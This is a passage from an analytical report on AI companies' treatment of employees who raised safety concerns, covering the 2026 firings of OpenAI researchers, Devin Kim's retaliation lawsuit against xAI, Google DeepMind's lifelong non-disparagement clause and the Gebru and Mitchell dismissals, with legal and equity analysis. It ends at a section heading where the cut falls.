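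In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other critics of OpenAI see hypocrisy in the sequence of events (Koch 2026). On 12 September Altman called giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Two days later OpenAI fired the man who had been dealing with an outside evaluator. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and is hardly neutral. The sequence looks bad, but a company can consistently welcome evaluators through official channels and forbid staff to brief them informally. Whether OpenAI was doing this depends on what official channels it had in August.

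### The Signal messages

A more specific explanation emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that their encrypted Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, were set to delete messages automatically. Constantin (2026) relays this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* and reports that the researchers insist they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

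Many people in the technology industry routinely use disappearing messages, so using them does not by itself suggest a leak. But an employee who uses them to discuss an investigation with an outside investigator may be breaking a record-keeping rule, whatever the messages said. Once the messages have disappeared, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether the researchers shared secrets. Redwood had permission to see some of OpenAI's internal records, so it matters whether the chats went beyond what Greenblatt was already allowed to know.

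The phone checks might worry other staff more than the firings did. An employee who thinks the company may ask to see their phone has a reason to avoid contacting a journalist, a regulator or even a friend at METR.

On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They wanted to know whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups, and gave the company until 13 November to answer these and other questions.

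The word "whistleblowers" does not fit the researchers' defence well. Korbak and Balesni say that they were doing authorised work with authorised partners and disclosed no secrets. That might leave them with weaker legal protection than someone who had deliberately reported a danger to a regulator, because most whistleblower laws protect people who make a report, and they deny having made one.

### How much dissent OpenAI allowed

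In July 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition for ways to slow automated AI development. They made up roughly three in ten of the signatories across the industry, who also included Anthropic's Dario Amodei. No report describes OpenAI punishing anyone for signing, and the company could not easily have singled people out among so many. The petition concerned the whole industry rather than a fault in any one company's model, so it is better evidence that staff could express opinions than that they could reveal problems.

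Some internal criticism also changed what OpenAI did. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's technology, and how fast it was advancing, ultimately drove its policies.

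Curi attributes this influence to scarcity. A few researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that drives one out may lose that person to a competitor. Their high pay gives them something to lose, but it also reflects their bargaining power. A program manager or a recent recruit has much less bargaining power. Curi took the October firings as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only limited dissent.

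Staff can also speak freely and have little effect. The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI punished the two employees. Their case suggests that managers may more often hear internal critics out without acting on their concerns than punish them.

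David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Robinson's job gives his criticism some weight, because those reports are one of the main ways outsiders learn how OpenAI tests its models. But this is one person's judgement, and his resignation does not show that the company retaliates against critics. Together with the petition, it suggests that many employees felt able to object and that some no longer believed objecting helped.

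### Why timing cannot settle the question

In all three episodes, OpenAI dismissed people who had recently raised concerns. The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation, because raising concerns is part of safety work and almost any safety researcher who loses their job will have raised one recently.

Suppose 90 of a company's 100 safety researchers have objected to something in the past three months. If the company fires three of the researchers for unrelated reasons, there is a 73% chance that all three will be recent objectors. In an accounts department of 100 where only five people have reported fraud, the chance that three people fired for unrelated reasons would all be among those five is about 1 in 16,000. Finding that all three had raised concerns would therefore be close to proof of retaliation in the accounts department, but nearly worthless as evidence of it among the safety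 researchers.

Beiermeister's case falls between the two, because few executives oppose a particular product just before its launch. But a long gap between a complaint and a dismissal does not rule out retaliation, because a company that wants to punish a critic can wait six months for a better excuse. Some laws let a court presume retaliation when a dismissal closely follows a complaint, but the employer can rebut the presumption.

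Both explanations can be true at once. An employee may have broken a real rule, and the company may have looked for the breach only because the employee was a nuisance. Lawyers call the stated reason a pretext when it is not the real one. To detect a pretext, an outsider needs to know how the company treated employees who broke the same rule but had never criticised the company.

| Evidence | Would suggest retaliation | Would suggest real misconduct | What is public about the 2026 firings |
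|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the investigation | It began after a safety objection, at the request of someone the objection embarrassed | It began with a routine security alert | Nothing |
| Rules at the time | Unclear, or written afterwards | Clear, and the employee had seen them | The researchers say the rules were still changing; OpenAI says they were clear |
| Treatment of colleagues | Others shared similar material and kept their jobs | OpenAI fired people for this whatever their views | Nothing |
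| Material shared | Harmless, or covered by an agreement with the evaluator | Secrets that the evaluator had no permission to see | The researchers deny sharing secrets; some messages may no longer exist |
| Company's explanation | It changes when someone challenges it | It stays the same and becomes more specific | Consistent but vague |

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. A court could order it to hand over the records, or an independent investigator could examine them privately if the company agreed. Based on what is public, the researchers have the stronger argument about process, because OpenAI has not answered their claim that it gave them no written reasons. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it had a good reason to fire them.

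### What the dismissals cost in equity

The researchers did not mention equity in their letter, and what happened to their equity is unknown. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, so she had been there at most 21 months. On an ordinary four-year schedule, at least 56% of her original grant would have been unvested. If that grant was the same size as the hypothetical engineer's in the earlier example, she would have lost at least $627,000 at the grant price. The real figure could be far higher or lower, and Curi notes that some top researchers have more favourable vesting schedules.

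Their vested equity should be safer because of the promises OpenAI made in 2024. But the 2023 equity contract allowed a holder to be removed for "cause", and an employer that has just accused someone of serious misconduct might argue that it has cause. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's current contracts contain a similar power, and none of the three has said that the company has tried to use it.

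## Devin Kim's retaliation lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who lost his job at Elon Musk's xAI in September 2025, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026 in the Superior Court of Santa Clara County, California. He alleges that xAI fired him for warning that its chatbot, Grok, was unsafe. His lawsuit could force xAI to show its evidence. The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have argued their case in letters and interviews, which can't force OpenAI to do the same. But Kim could lose even if every warning was correct, because California's main whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

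### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early hire and rose to a leadership post within months, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He led development of tools for post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a trained model behaves.

Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that Kim says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok could discriminate, spread misinformation and help people develop dangerous weapons. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety measures he asked for, then abruptly fired him just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. According to the technology blog Beeble, Kim also alleges that Ba wanted to reach superintelligence quickly and told him that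 AI would kill everyone anyway.

Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. He says Musk expected xAI to put appropriate safety testing in place, and that Ba flouted those instructions. Musk had founded xAI in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. Reports of the lawsuit include no response from Ba.

Kim sued three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares in an offering expected to raise about $75 billion. California gives dismissed employees at least two years to bring claims like his, so he could have waited. He may have chosen that week because bad publicity would hurt SpaceX most then, which would improve his chances of a settlement. The timing is little evidence for or against his account, since the events he describes had happened nine months earlier.

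### What he must prove for retaliation

Kim's retaliation claim rests on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. He has to show that each of the following is more likely than not:

1. He reported a problem to someone with authority over him, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. Complaining to Ba counts, even if Ba was the cause of the problem.
2. He had reasonable cause to believe that the information revealed a violation of a law or regulation. He doesn't have to be right about the violation.
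3. xAI punished him. Dismissal clearly qualifies.
4. His report contributed to the dismissal. It does not have to be the only reason, or even the main one.

If Kim proves all four, xAI can still win, but it must meet a higher standard of proof. It has to show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to his reports. The California Supreme Court confirmed this rule in 2022 in the case of Wallen Lawson, a paint company employee who had reported his supervisor for ordering staff to mis-tint slow-selling paint.

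xAI would have a strong defence if it produced a plan from July 2025 to close Kim's team and everyone else on the team had also lost their jobs. A note about poor performance would be much weaker evidence if Ba wrote it in September, after months of argument about safety.

Timing should help Kim more than it helps the OpenAI researchers, who raised concerns as a routine part of their work. Kim's main job was building tools, so a dismissal days before a particular presentation stands out more. SB 497, a California law in force since 2024, may also let him ask the court to presume retaliation if xAI fired him within 90 days of a protected report. But the timing means little if Ba didn't know about the presentation, or had decided to fire him before anyone scheduled it. Emails and calendar entries should show whether either is true, and a lawsuit lets Kim's lawyers demand them.

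### Why the complaint ties safety to unlawful acts

The second item on the list is probably Kim's biggest difficulty. In September 2025, no general California or federal law required a company to test a chatbot for dangerous abilities before releasing it. An engineer who told a manager "Grok could get people killed" would have been describing a danger, but not necessarily a violation of the law.

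Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, a California employment law firm not involved in the case, describes section 1102.5 as also protecting reports of threats to public health or safety in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. The section's wording is narrower, covering only reports of violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and of unsafe conditions for the employees themselves.

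This explains why Kim's lawyers wrote in the complaint, quoted by Claims Journal, that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". Their examples ranged from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. According to Beeble, the complaint refers to laws on the internet, consumer protection and explosives.

Some of these links are easier to defend than others. Discrimination law applies if an employer uses Grok to sort job applications and Grok marks down women, but xAI could argue that the employer broke the law, not xAI. A federal statute bans teaching someone to make a bomb if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent crime or knows that the learner does. The maker of a general chatbot rarely knows what a particular user is planning, so the explosives danger, which would alarm the public most, could be the hardest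 to turn into a legal claim. Consumer protection law may suit Kim better, for example if xAI told customers that Grok had safeguards that Kim knew it lacked.

The word "would" in the complaint could also weaken Kim's case, because xAI might argue that he predicted future violations and never reported an actual one. His case would be stronger if his warnings included things Grok had already done, such as giving a tester instructions for a bomb.

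Kim may also have a claim under Section 1102.5's protection for employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Kim says the company pressured him to bypass safety features. The protection could apply if he refused and if bypassing the features would have broken a law.

A newer state law, SB 53, protects certain staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic dangers, even if the danger breaks no other law. But its protections began in January 2026, more than three months after Kim's dismissal. Congress had not passed an equivalent law either.

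### The claim for wrongful discharge

Kim also accuses the companies of wrongful discharge. California employers can normally dismiss people for any reason or none, but courts make an exception when the reason violates a fundamental public policy. Kim must identify a constitutional provision, statute or regulation that contains the policy. The policy must benefit the public as a whole and have been well established when he lost his job. He must also show that his warnings were a substantial reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that they contributed to it.

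The closest precedent may be a 1998 case about aircraft parts. Richard Green, a quality inspector, complained to managers that his employer was shipping parts that had failed inspection, and later lost his job. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal air safety regulations expressed a public policy of protecting passengers. Kim's case is similar, but AI had almost no comparable safety regulations, so his lawyers have to rely on a public policy found in laws written for other purposes.

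The claim is still worth bringing because it could lead to punitive damages, which Kim has requested and which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. To win them against a company, he would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud involving someone senior. Ba would probably qualify as a co-founder. The remark about AI killing everyone would make an impression on a jury, but it is evidence of Ba's attitude to safety and doesn't prove why he fired Kim.

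### A dispute with a supervisor

Even if Ba ignored Musk's instructions, that would not excuse xAI, because a company is generally responsible when a manager fires someone on its behalf. It may even help Kim, because xAI would struggle to call him a nuisance for requesting tests that its chief executive wanted, and its lawyers might have to choose between defending Ba and agreeing with Musk.

xAI could also turn the allegation around. If Musk wanted safety testing, the company can say that its leaders welcomed warnings like Kim's and that Ba must have fired him for another reason. Kim's answer would presumably be that Ba fired him to stop those leaders from hearing the presentation. Whether Musk gave such instructions, and whether he knew about the dismissal, are both things his own messages could show.

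### What the companies have said

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment when Kim sued. Reports since then give no reason from either company for dismissing him, so there is not yet a public explanation to test, as there is in the OpenAI cases.

xAI came closest to responding at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety on 16 October 2026. The company had missed an earlier hearing and attended this one only under subpoena, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Its government affairs manager, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations. Council Speaker Julie Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed the witness was lying, Kang reports.

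Castillo Madrid could easily have known nothing about the dismissal itself, since SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*), about five months after it happened. She is less likely to have missed the allegations, since the national press had covered them for months and Kim was a witness at the same hearing. But Menin offered no proof in the published reports. The company may have sent someone who knew little, which would have spared its lawyers from defending her answers later.

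Kim told the Council that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. xAI could easily check this figure, though it might object that other staff worked on safety under different job titles.

Other evidence suggests that Grok's safeguards were weak. Menin showed the hearing that Grok could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim sued months after a worldwide outcry over people using Grok to digitally undress others. These incidents make his general complaint more believable, but his reported warnings were about discrimination, misinformation and weapons rather than sexualised images. A court will also judge whether his beliefs were reasonable given what he knew in 2025, not what Grok did later.

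### Where the case stands

Kim's claims are unproven, and public reports show no ruling or settlement as of early December 2026. The parties may dispute early on whether SpaceX belongs in the case. It did not own xAI when Ba fired Kim, and a parent company is not automatically liable for what a subsidiary did before the parent bought it. If the court removed SpaceX, Kim could continue the case against xAI.

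A more serious risk for Kim is arbitration. Whether he agreed to it when he joined xAI is not public. If he did, the company could ask the judge to send the dispute to a private arbitrator, and Ba's emails might never become public. Nothing reported about his case suggests that he could avoid arbitration under the sexual harassment law that Sarah Wynn-Williams is relying on against Meta. A settlement could also keep the evidence private.

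### His post at the Center for AI Safety

A week before he sued, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. The center's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), said he had led post-training tools and research infrastructure at xAI but did not mention his dismissal.

Both sides can use the appointment. Kim's lawyers can argue that a respected safety organisation would be unlikely to put him in charge of its research if he knew little about the subject or had invented his concerns. They can also cite his earlier work on trust and safety systems at Scale AI, a training data supplier.

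xAI can reply that Kim now has a professional interest in presenting AI companies as reckless, and that the lawsuit brings publicity to his new employer. It might add that the Center's own announcement describes his xAI job as engineering and says nothing about safety work there. But section 1102.5 does not require safety to be part of his job. His motives for suing in 2026 also matter less than what he told Ba in 2025, and any messages from that time would predate the new post.

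Kim's salary at the Center will also reduce his claim for lost wages from June 2026 onwards. Dismissed employees must make reasonable efforts to find similar work, and courts normally subtract their new earnings from their lost pay.

### The equity he lost

Kim's new salary does not replace his equity, because a non-profit has no shares to give. Lost equity appears to be part of the case, since Kim alleges that he forfeited equity when xAI dismissed him, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug. The amount of equity is not public, and he has not said how much he wants in damages.

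Kim spent at most 21 months at xAI. On an ordinary four-year schedule, more than half of his original grant would have been unvested. There are no reports that xAI tried to take back vested equity or offered him severance in return for his silence. He seems to have lost only unvested equity.

If he wins, the court may have to decide what that equity was worth. A hypothetical employee with a $1 million grant might be dismissed after 18 months, with $375,000 vested and $625,000 forfeited. If the share price has doubled by the trial, the employee will ask for $1.25 million. The company will argue for $625,000, or for less on the grounds that the employee might have quit before the rest vested.

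Courts have not settled whether such employees can recover unvested equity. If they can, an AI company that illegally fires a critic risks having to pay for the shares it cancelled, possibly at a much higher price. If they cannot, an early employee at a fast-growing company could win in court and still be far worse off than a colleague who kept quiet until the grant vested.

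## Google's restrictions on what its AI researchers may publish and say

To get their jobs, many of the London staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed contracts that forbid them to criticise Google in public for the rest of their lives. Some of them want the ban removed so that they can warn people about the risks of AI.

The Washington Post broke the story on 3 November 2026, and most later reports draw on it. The term is a non-disparagement clause, although some of these reports, including The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, call it an NDA. Removing it would let staff give their opinions of Google but would not let them reveal its secrets.

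### The clause in the London contracts

The Post read one contract and interviewed two DeepMind employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). The number of people the clause binds is not public. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about it, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the London workforce at 1,200, so if "dozens" means 50 people, about 4% took part. Some of them may not have objected to the clause, and other employees may have preferred not to complain about their contracts on a platform their employer can read.

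OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obtained promises not to criticise the company mostly from departing staff. Many DeepMind staff signed theirs as a condition of employment, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). They therefore received no separate payment for their silence, and they gave up the right to criticise the company before they had seen how it operated.

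No report describes Google tying the clause to equity, and former staff can sell their vested shares on the stock market without Google's help. The main financial threat is a lawsuit. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who defied the clause in October, had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but she said the risk of "being sued by Google is different" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

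Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli armed forces. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with other researchers' fears that AI might one day turn against humanity. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, had resigned over similar concerns earlier that month. The two departures led UK colleagues to check their own contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The dispute over military work thus grew into one over whether staff could speak about AI's dangers in general.

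Liguori told the BBC that she was speaking despite the ban because, in her view, stating facts is not criticism, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of the interview (王, 2026). That may not protect her, because Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams shows that a true statement can still breach a non-disparagement clause, depending on the clause's exact wording.

### What staff want and what Google has offered

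The staff want Google to remove the clause from contracts they have already signed. Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem ‘revelar a verdade sobre a IA’* (2026) describes the aim as legal certainty for people who voice their concerns. In the published accounts, the staff have not asked for permission to reveal trade secrets or unpublished test results.

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google has also dropped the post-employment ban from contracts for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and the company said that staff could raise concerns through internal channels.

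These concessions help current DeepMind staff the least. The executive's promise covers only criticism made after leaving, and the reported change to new contracts removes only the restriction that continues after the job ends. Many employers expect their staff not to attack them in public, but the restriction still binds the people who know the most about DeepMind's current models.

Former staff have to decide how far to trust the promise. An English court may hold a company to an assurance that people have relied on, but the company can sometimes withdraw it after giving reasonable notice. Amending the contracts would settle the matter, and Google would lose little by doing so if it really does not intend to enforce the clause. UK whistleblowing law already voids gagging terms to the extent that they block certain disclosures.

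One anonymous employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". The clause and its lifelong duration are documented, but that motive is an inference. Google may have used a standard contract that nobody reconsidered, much as Anthropic seems to have done with its severance letters, though the clause could still intimidate people even if that wasn't its purpose.

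Google has retreated from a ban on speech before. In 2024 its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, emailed employees to tell them not to discuss a US government antitrust case against the company. Search Engine World's *Google Reverses Course and Ends Employee Gag Order* reports that Google lifted the ban in a settlement after a union filed a labour complaint. London staff will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for all 1,200 of them. The organisers' main reported demand is a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, but a recognised union could also press for the same change to everyone's contract, so that individuals wouldn't have to ask for it themselves.

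### How far the clause has kept people quiet

Liguori told the BBC that people at Google feared retaliation and felt watched. Kirsch wrote, in a post quoted in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), that staff were scared to speak about AI safety because of their contracts. Both worked at Google and could have heard this from colleagues, but no survey shows how common the fear is.

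Some DeepMind staff have criticised Google openly while still employed there. Liguori told Bloomberg that managers had answered workers' concerns about military AI by asking them to trust the leadership, and that "it's all left very broad", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Alex Turner, a research scientist, posted on X about spending two months trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026). *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a long account he published after leaving, describes his talks with senior executives. One current and one former DeepMind researcher also signed the 2024 open letter asking for a right to warn the public.

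These examples show that the clause doesn't silence everyone. They are weaker evidence of how Google would treat someone who revealed a danger it wanted to keep quiet, because the military contracts were already public. Turner also appears to have been based in California, so he may never have signed the London clause.

Google did restrict what Liguori could say inside the company. She says a senior manager refused to let her raise Project Nimbus, Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, at a team meeting. She also says that when she shared news articles about the contract on internal channels, posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Such a rule can keep discussion civil, but here enforcing it also removed the central allegation.

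Another DeepMind engineer has brought a legal claim over similar internal criticism. *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026), by the legal campaign group Foxglove, says the engineer used emails, internal forums and flyers to oppose Google's work for the Israeli government, and helped organise a petition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal* reports that Google concluded the engineer had resigned after meetings with a manager. The engineer denies resigning and alleges unfair dismissal. Google DeepMind disputes that account.

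### Timnit Gebru and the language model paper

Google's best-known dispute with an AI researcher also centered on whether she had resigned. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and six others, most of them Google colleagues, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the large language models that now power chatbots. They argued that such models use a lot of energy, learn prejudices from a body of text too large for anyone to check, and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand what they write. Google was already using one of these models in its search engine.

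In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and what they had said. She wrote that if Google refused, she would agree a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

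The two sides largely agree about these events. Gebru had offered to leave later if Google rejected her conditions. Google rejected them and ended her employment that day. Most people would call that a dismissal, though Google can fairly say that she mentioned leaving first.

Google's reason for blocking the paper is harder to judge. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He added that the authors had allowed one day for internal review instead of the required two weeks. Colleagues answered that nearly half of Google's papers reached internal reviewers a day or less before the deadline. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 with a note that some authors' employer had made them remove their names.

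Dean may have been right that the paper overlooked relevant work, even though a conference accepted it. But authors can usually fix such an omission by adding a few paragraphs, and Google instead told these authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the company also disliked the paper's message, though no published document shows a manager giving that as the reason.

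### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

Margaret Mitchell, who founded the ethics team and led it with Gebru, co-wrote the paper and publicly criticised how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential business documents and other employees' private data outside the company.

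Press reports said that Mitchell had used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. That would explain why she was collecting files, but it would not show whether she was entitled to take them. Google said she had sent thousands of internal files to outside accounts, and many companies would dismiss someone for that. But an employee who expects a dispute also has good reason to save evidence before losing access to it. As with OpenAI's firings, evidence is missing on how Google treats people who move similar files but have not criticised it.

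On the day it fired Mitchell, Google told staff that it had finished an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure. It announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures but did not publish the inquiry's findings. Within three months, the company had lost both leaders of the team whose job was to find fault with its technology.

In 2019 Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise a mass walkout at Google, said the company had told her to "abandon" her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay, according to AI Now Institute's *Google Walkout Organizer Leaves Company After Claims of Retaliation*. Google denied retaliating against her.

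### How review before publication works

Technology companies usually review their researchers' papers before anyone outside sees them. Reviewers look for trade secrets, personal data, and inventions the company may want to patent, and some comment on the quality of the research. Almost any request they make can have a proper purpose, so suppression is hard to spot. Suppose a Google researcher finds that a company chatbot reveals personal data in 2% of long conversations.

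| Reviewer's request | Proper purpose | When it would suppress criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out how Google trained the model | Protects a trade secret | Readers cannot understand the flaw without it |
| Test more conversations | Makes the 2% figure more reliable | Reviewers ask this only of unflattering papers |
| Wait 90 days | Lets engineers fix the leak before anyone exploits it | The wait keeps growing, or engineers have already fixed it |
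| Call the leak "an area for improvement" | Very little | It hides how serious the problem is |

Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for sensitive topics, such as facial analysis and the classification of people by race or gender. The review required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. In at least three cases, according to Reuters, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. A senior manager told researchers to take care to sound positive in a paper on content recommendation systems. These reports are better evidence of a pattern than Gebru's case alone because they involve other authors and subjects.

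More recent restrictions seem to have been more about competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former DeepMind researchers, reported that the laboratory had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. One employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against a competitor. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it gave affected companies time to fix the flaws before publication.

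A six-month delay can make a safety warning useless if the company has replaced the model by the time the paper appears, though the same delay may be harmless for a new training technique. Google could reduce suspicion by giving authors written reasons for a delay and letting them appeal to someone outside the product teams.

Google's review process covers what researchers publish as employees, and the London clause covers most of what they might say in their own names. If that clause had bound Gebru, her public account of how Google blocked the paper would probably have breached her contract.

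### Paid periods away from rivals

Some DeepMind staff in the UK are also bound by non-compete clauses, which stop them from joining a competitor for a set time after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the clauses lasted up to a year for some senior researchers and six months for some staff who worked on Gemini, and that DeepMind paid people while they waited. Google said that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

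Such a payment compensates researchers for staying away from rivals for a time, and no reported term of these clauses forbids criticism. English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest, such as trade secrets. A year's salary could even help a critic by providing an income without daily work for the company.

The benefit depends on whether the researcher has formally left the company. Some employers keep people employed while they wait, an arrangement known as garden leave. A researcher on garden leave still owes the company an employee's duties and could lose the salary by breaching them. Google's promise not to enforce the non-disparagement clause against former staff might not cover that researcher until the year was over, when much of what they knew would be out of date.

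Non-competes can also weaken dissent indirectly. Companies listen to top researchers partly because those researchers could quickly move to a competitor, and a year's wait makes that threat less convincing. It also makes resigning in protest more expensive. If the hypothetical engineer on $557,000 a year received only salary while waiting, the delay would cost about $278,500 in equity that a new employer might have granted. It is not publicly known whether DeepMind's payments replace lost equity, or whether the company treats a non-profit evaluator such as METR as a rival. If it does, the clause would keep safety researchers out of one of the few jobs where they could keep checking the industry's models.

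Google cannot use noncompete clauses in California, where the law voids nearly all of them, but a broad confidentiality agreement can have a similar effect. A Google employee there, known in court as John Doe, argued that his NDA barred him from even describing his job to another employer. A California judge agreed that Google's confidentiality terms were too broad, according to the newsletter C_NCENTRATE.

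## What the cases share, and whether money keeps insiders quiet

Google and the other four companies have relied on contracts and on their power over people's jobs. No public record shows any of the five taking back equity that a critic had already earned. The table compares the main cases. Its third column covers explicit threats and excludes the loss of unvested equity, which happens to everyone who leaves.

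| Case | Lever | Explicit threat to money | Carried out? | Company's explanation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, until May 2024 | Power over vested equity and tender offers | Yes | No known cancellation | It never took anyone's equity, and Altman did not know of the practice | Dropped after press coverage |
| Anthropic severance terms, until 2024 | Severance in return for silence, plus a secrecy clause | Only the severance itself | No known enforcement | Default terms that conflicted with its mission | Terms removed; former staff free to raise safety concerns |
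| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | None reported | No | Not applicable; he forfeited unvested equity by resigning | It has strong safeguards, and Amodei shared many of his views | Several colleagues backed him, with no reported punishment |
| Sarah Wynn-Williams, Meta, since 2025 | Severance agreement and arbitration | Yes, $50,000 a breach | Claim pending; order against her in force | She broke a voluntary agreement, and her book contains false claims | Her federal lawsuit is pending |
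| Six OpenAI staff, 2024 and 2026 | Dismissal | Known only for Aschenbrenner, under the exit agreement | Six people lost their jobs; effect on equity unknown | A leak, sex discrimination, mishandled information | Five dispute the reason; OpenAI stands by the dismissals |
| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | Dismissal | None reported | Kim says he lost equity with his job | None given | His lawsuit is pending |
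| Google DeepMind's London contracts | Lifelong non-disparagement clause | No, but some staff fear a lawsuit | No known lawsuit | Google encourages open dialogue | Ban after leaving dropped for new hires; old contracts unchanged |
| Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2020–21 | Loss of job | None reported | Both lost their jobs | Gebru resigned; Mitchell broke security rules | Google stood by both decisions |

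### Companies changed contracts but stood by dismissals

OpenAI dropped its exit terms six days after Vox first described them. Anthropic began removing its non-disparagement clauses within weeks of that story, and Google has given up part of its London clause. But nine people in the table lost their jobs, and no report describes any of them being rehired.

A journalist can print a contract for readers to judge, but most of the evidence about a dismissal stays in the company's files. A company can also back down more easily over a contract than over a dismissal. If it says it never meant to enforce a clause, it loses little by deleting it, whereas reinstating someone comes close to admitting retaliation.

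Meta is the exception, since it kept enforcing its agreement through months of bad publicity. It had paid a large sum for that agreement, and it was not competing to hire policy directors like Wynn-Williams. By contrast, an OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers.

Whenever a company has explained one of these dismissals, it has given a reason other than the employee's criticism. This is weak evidence either way, because a company would do so whether or not it had retaliated.

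Most of what people actually lost was unvested equity, which Coxon gave up by resigning and Kim says he lost along with his job.

### Critics who kept their jobs

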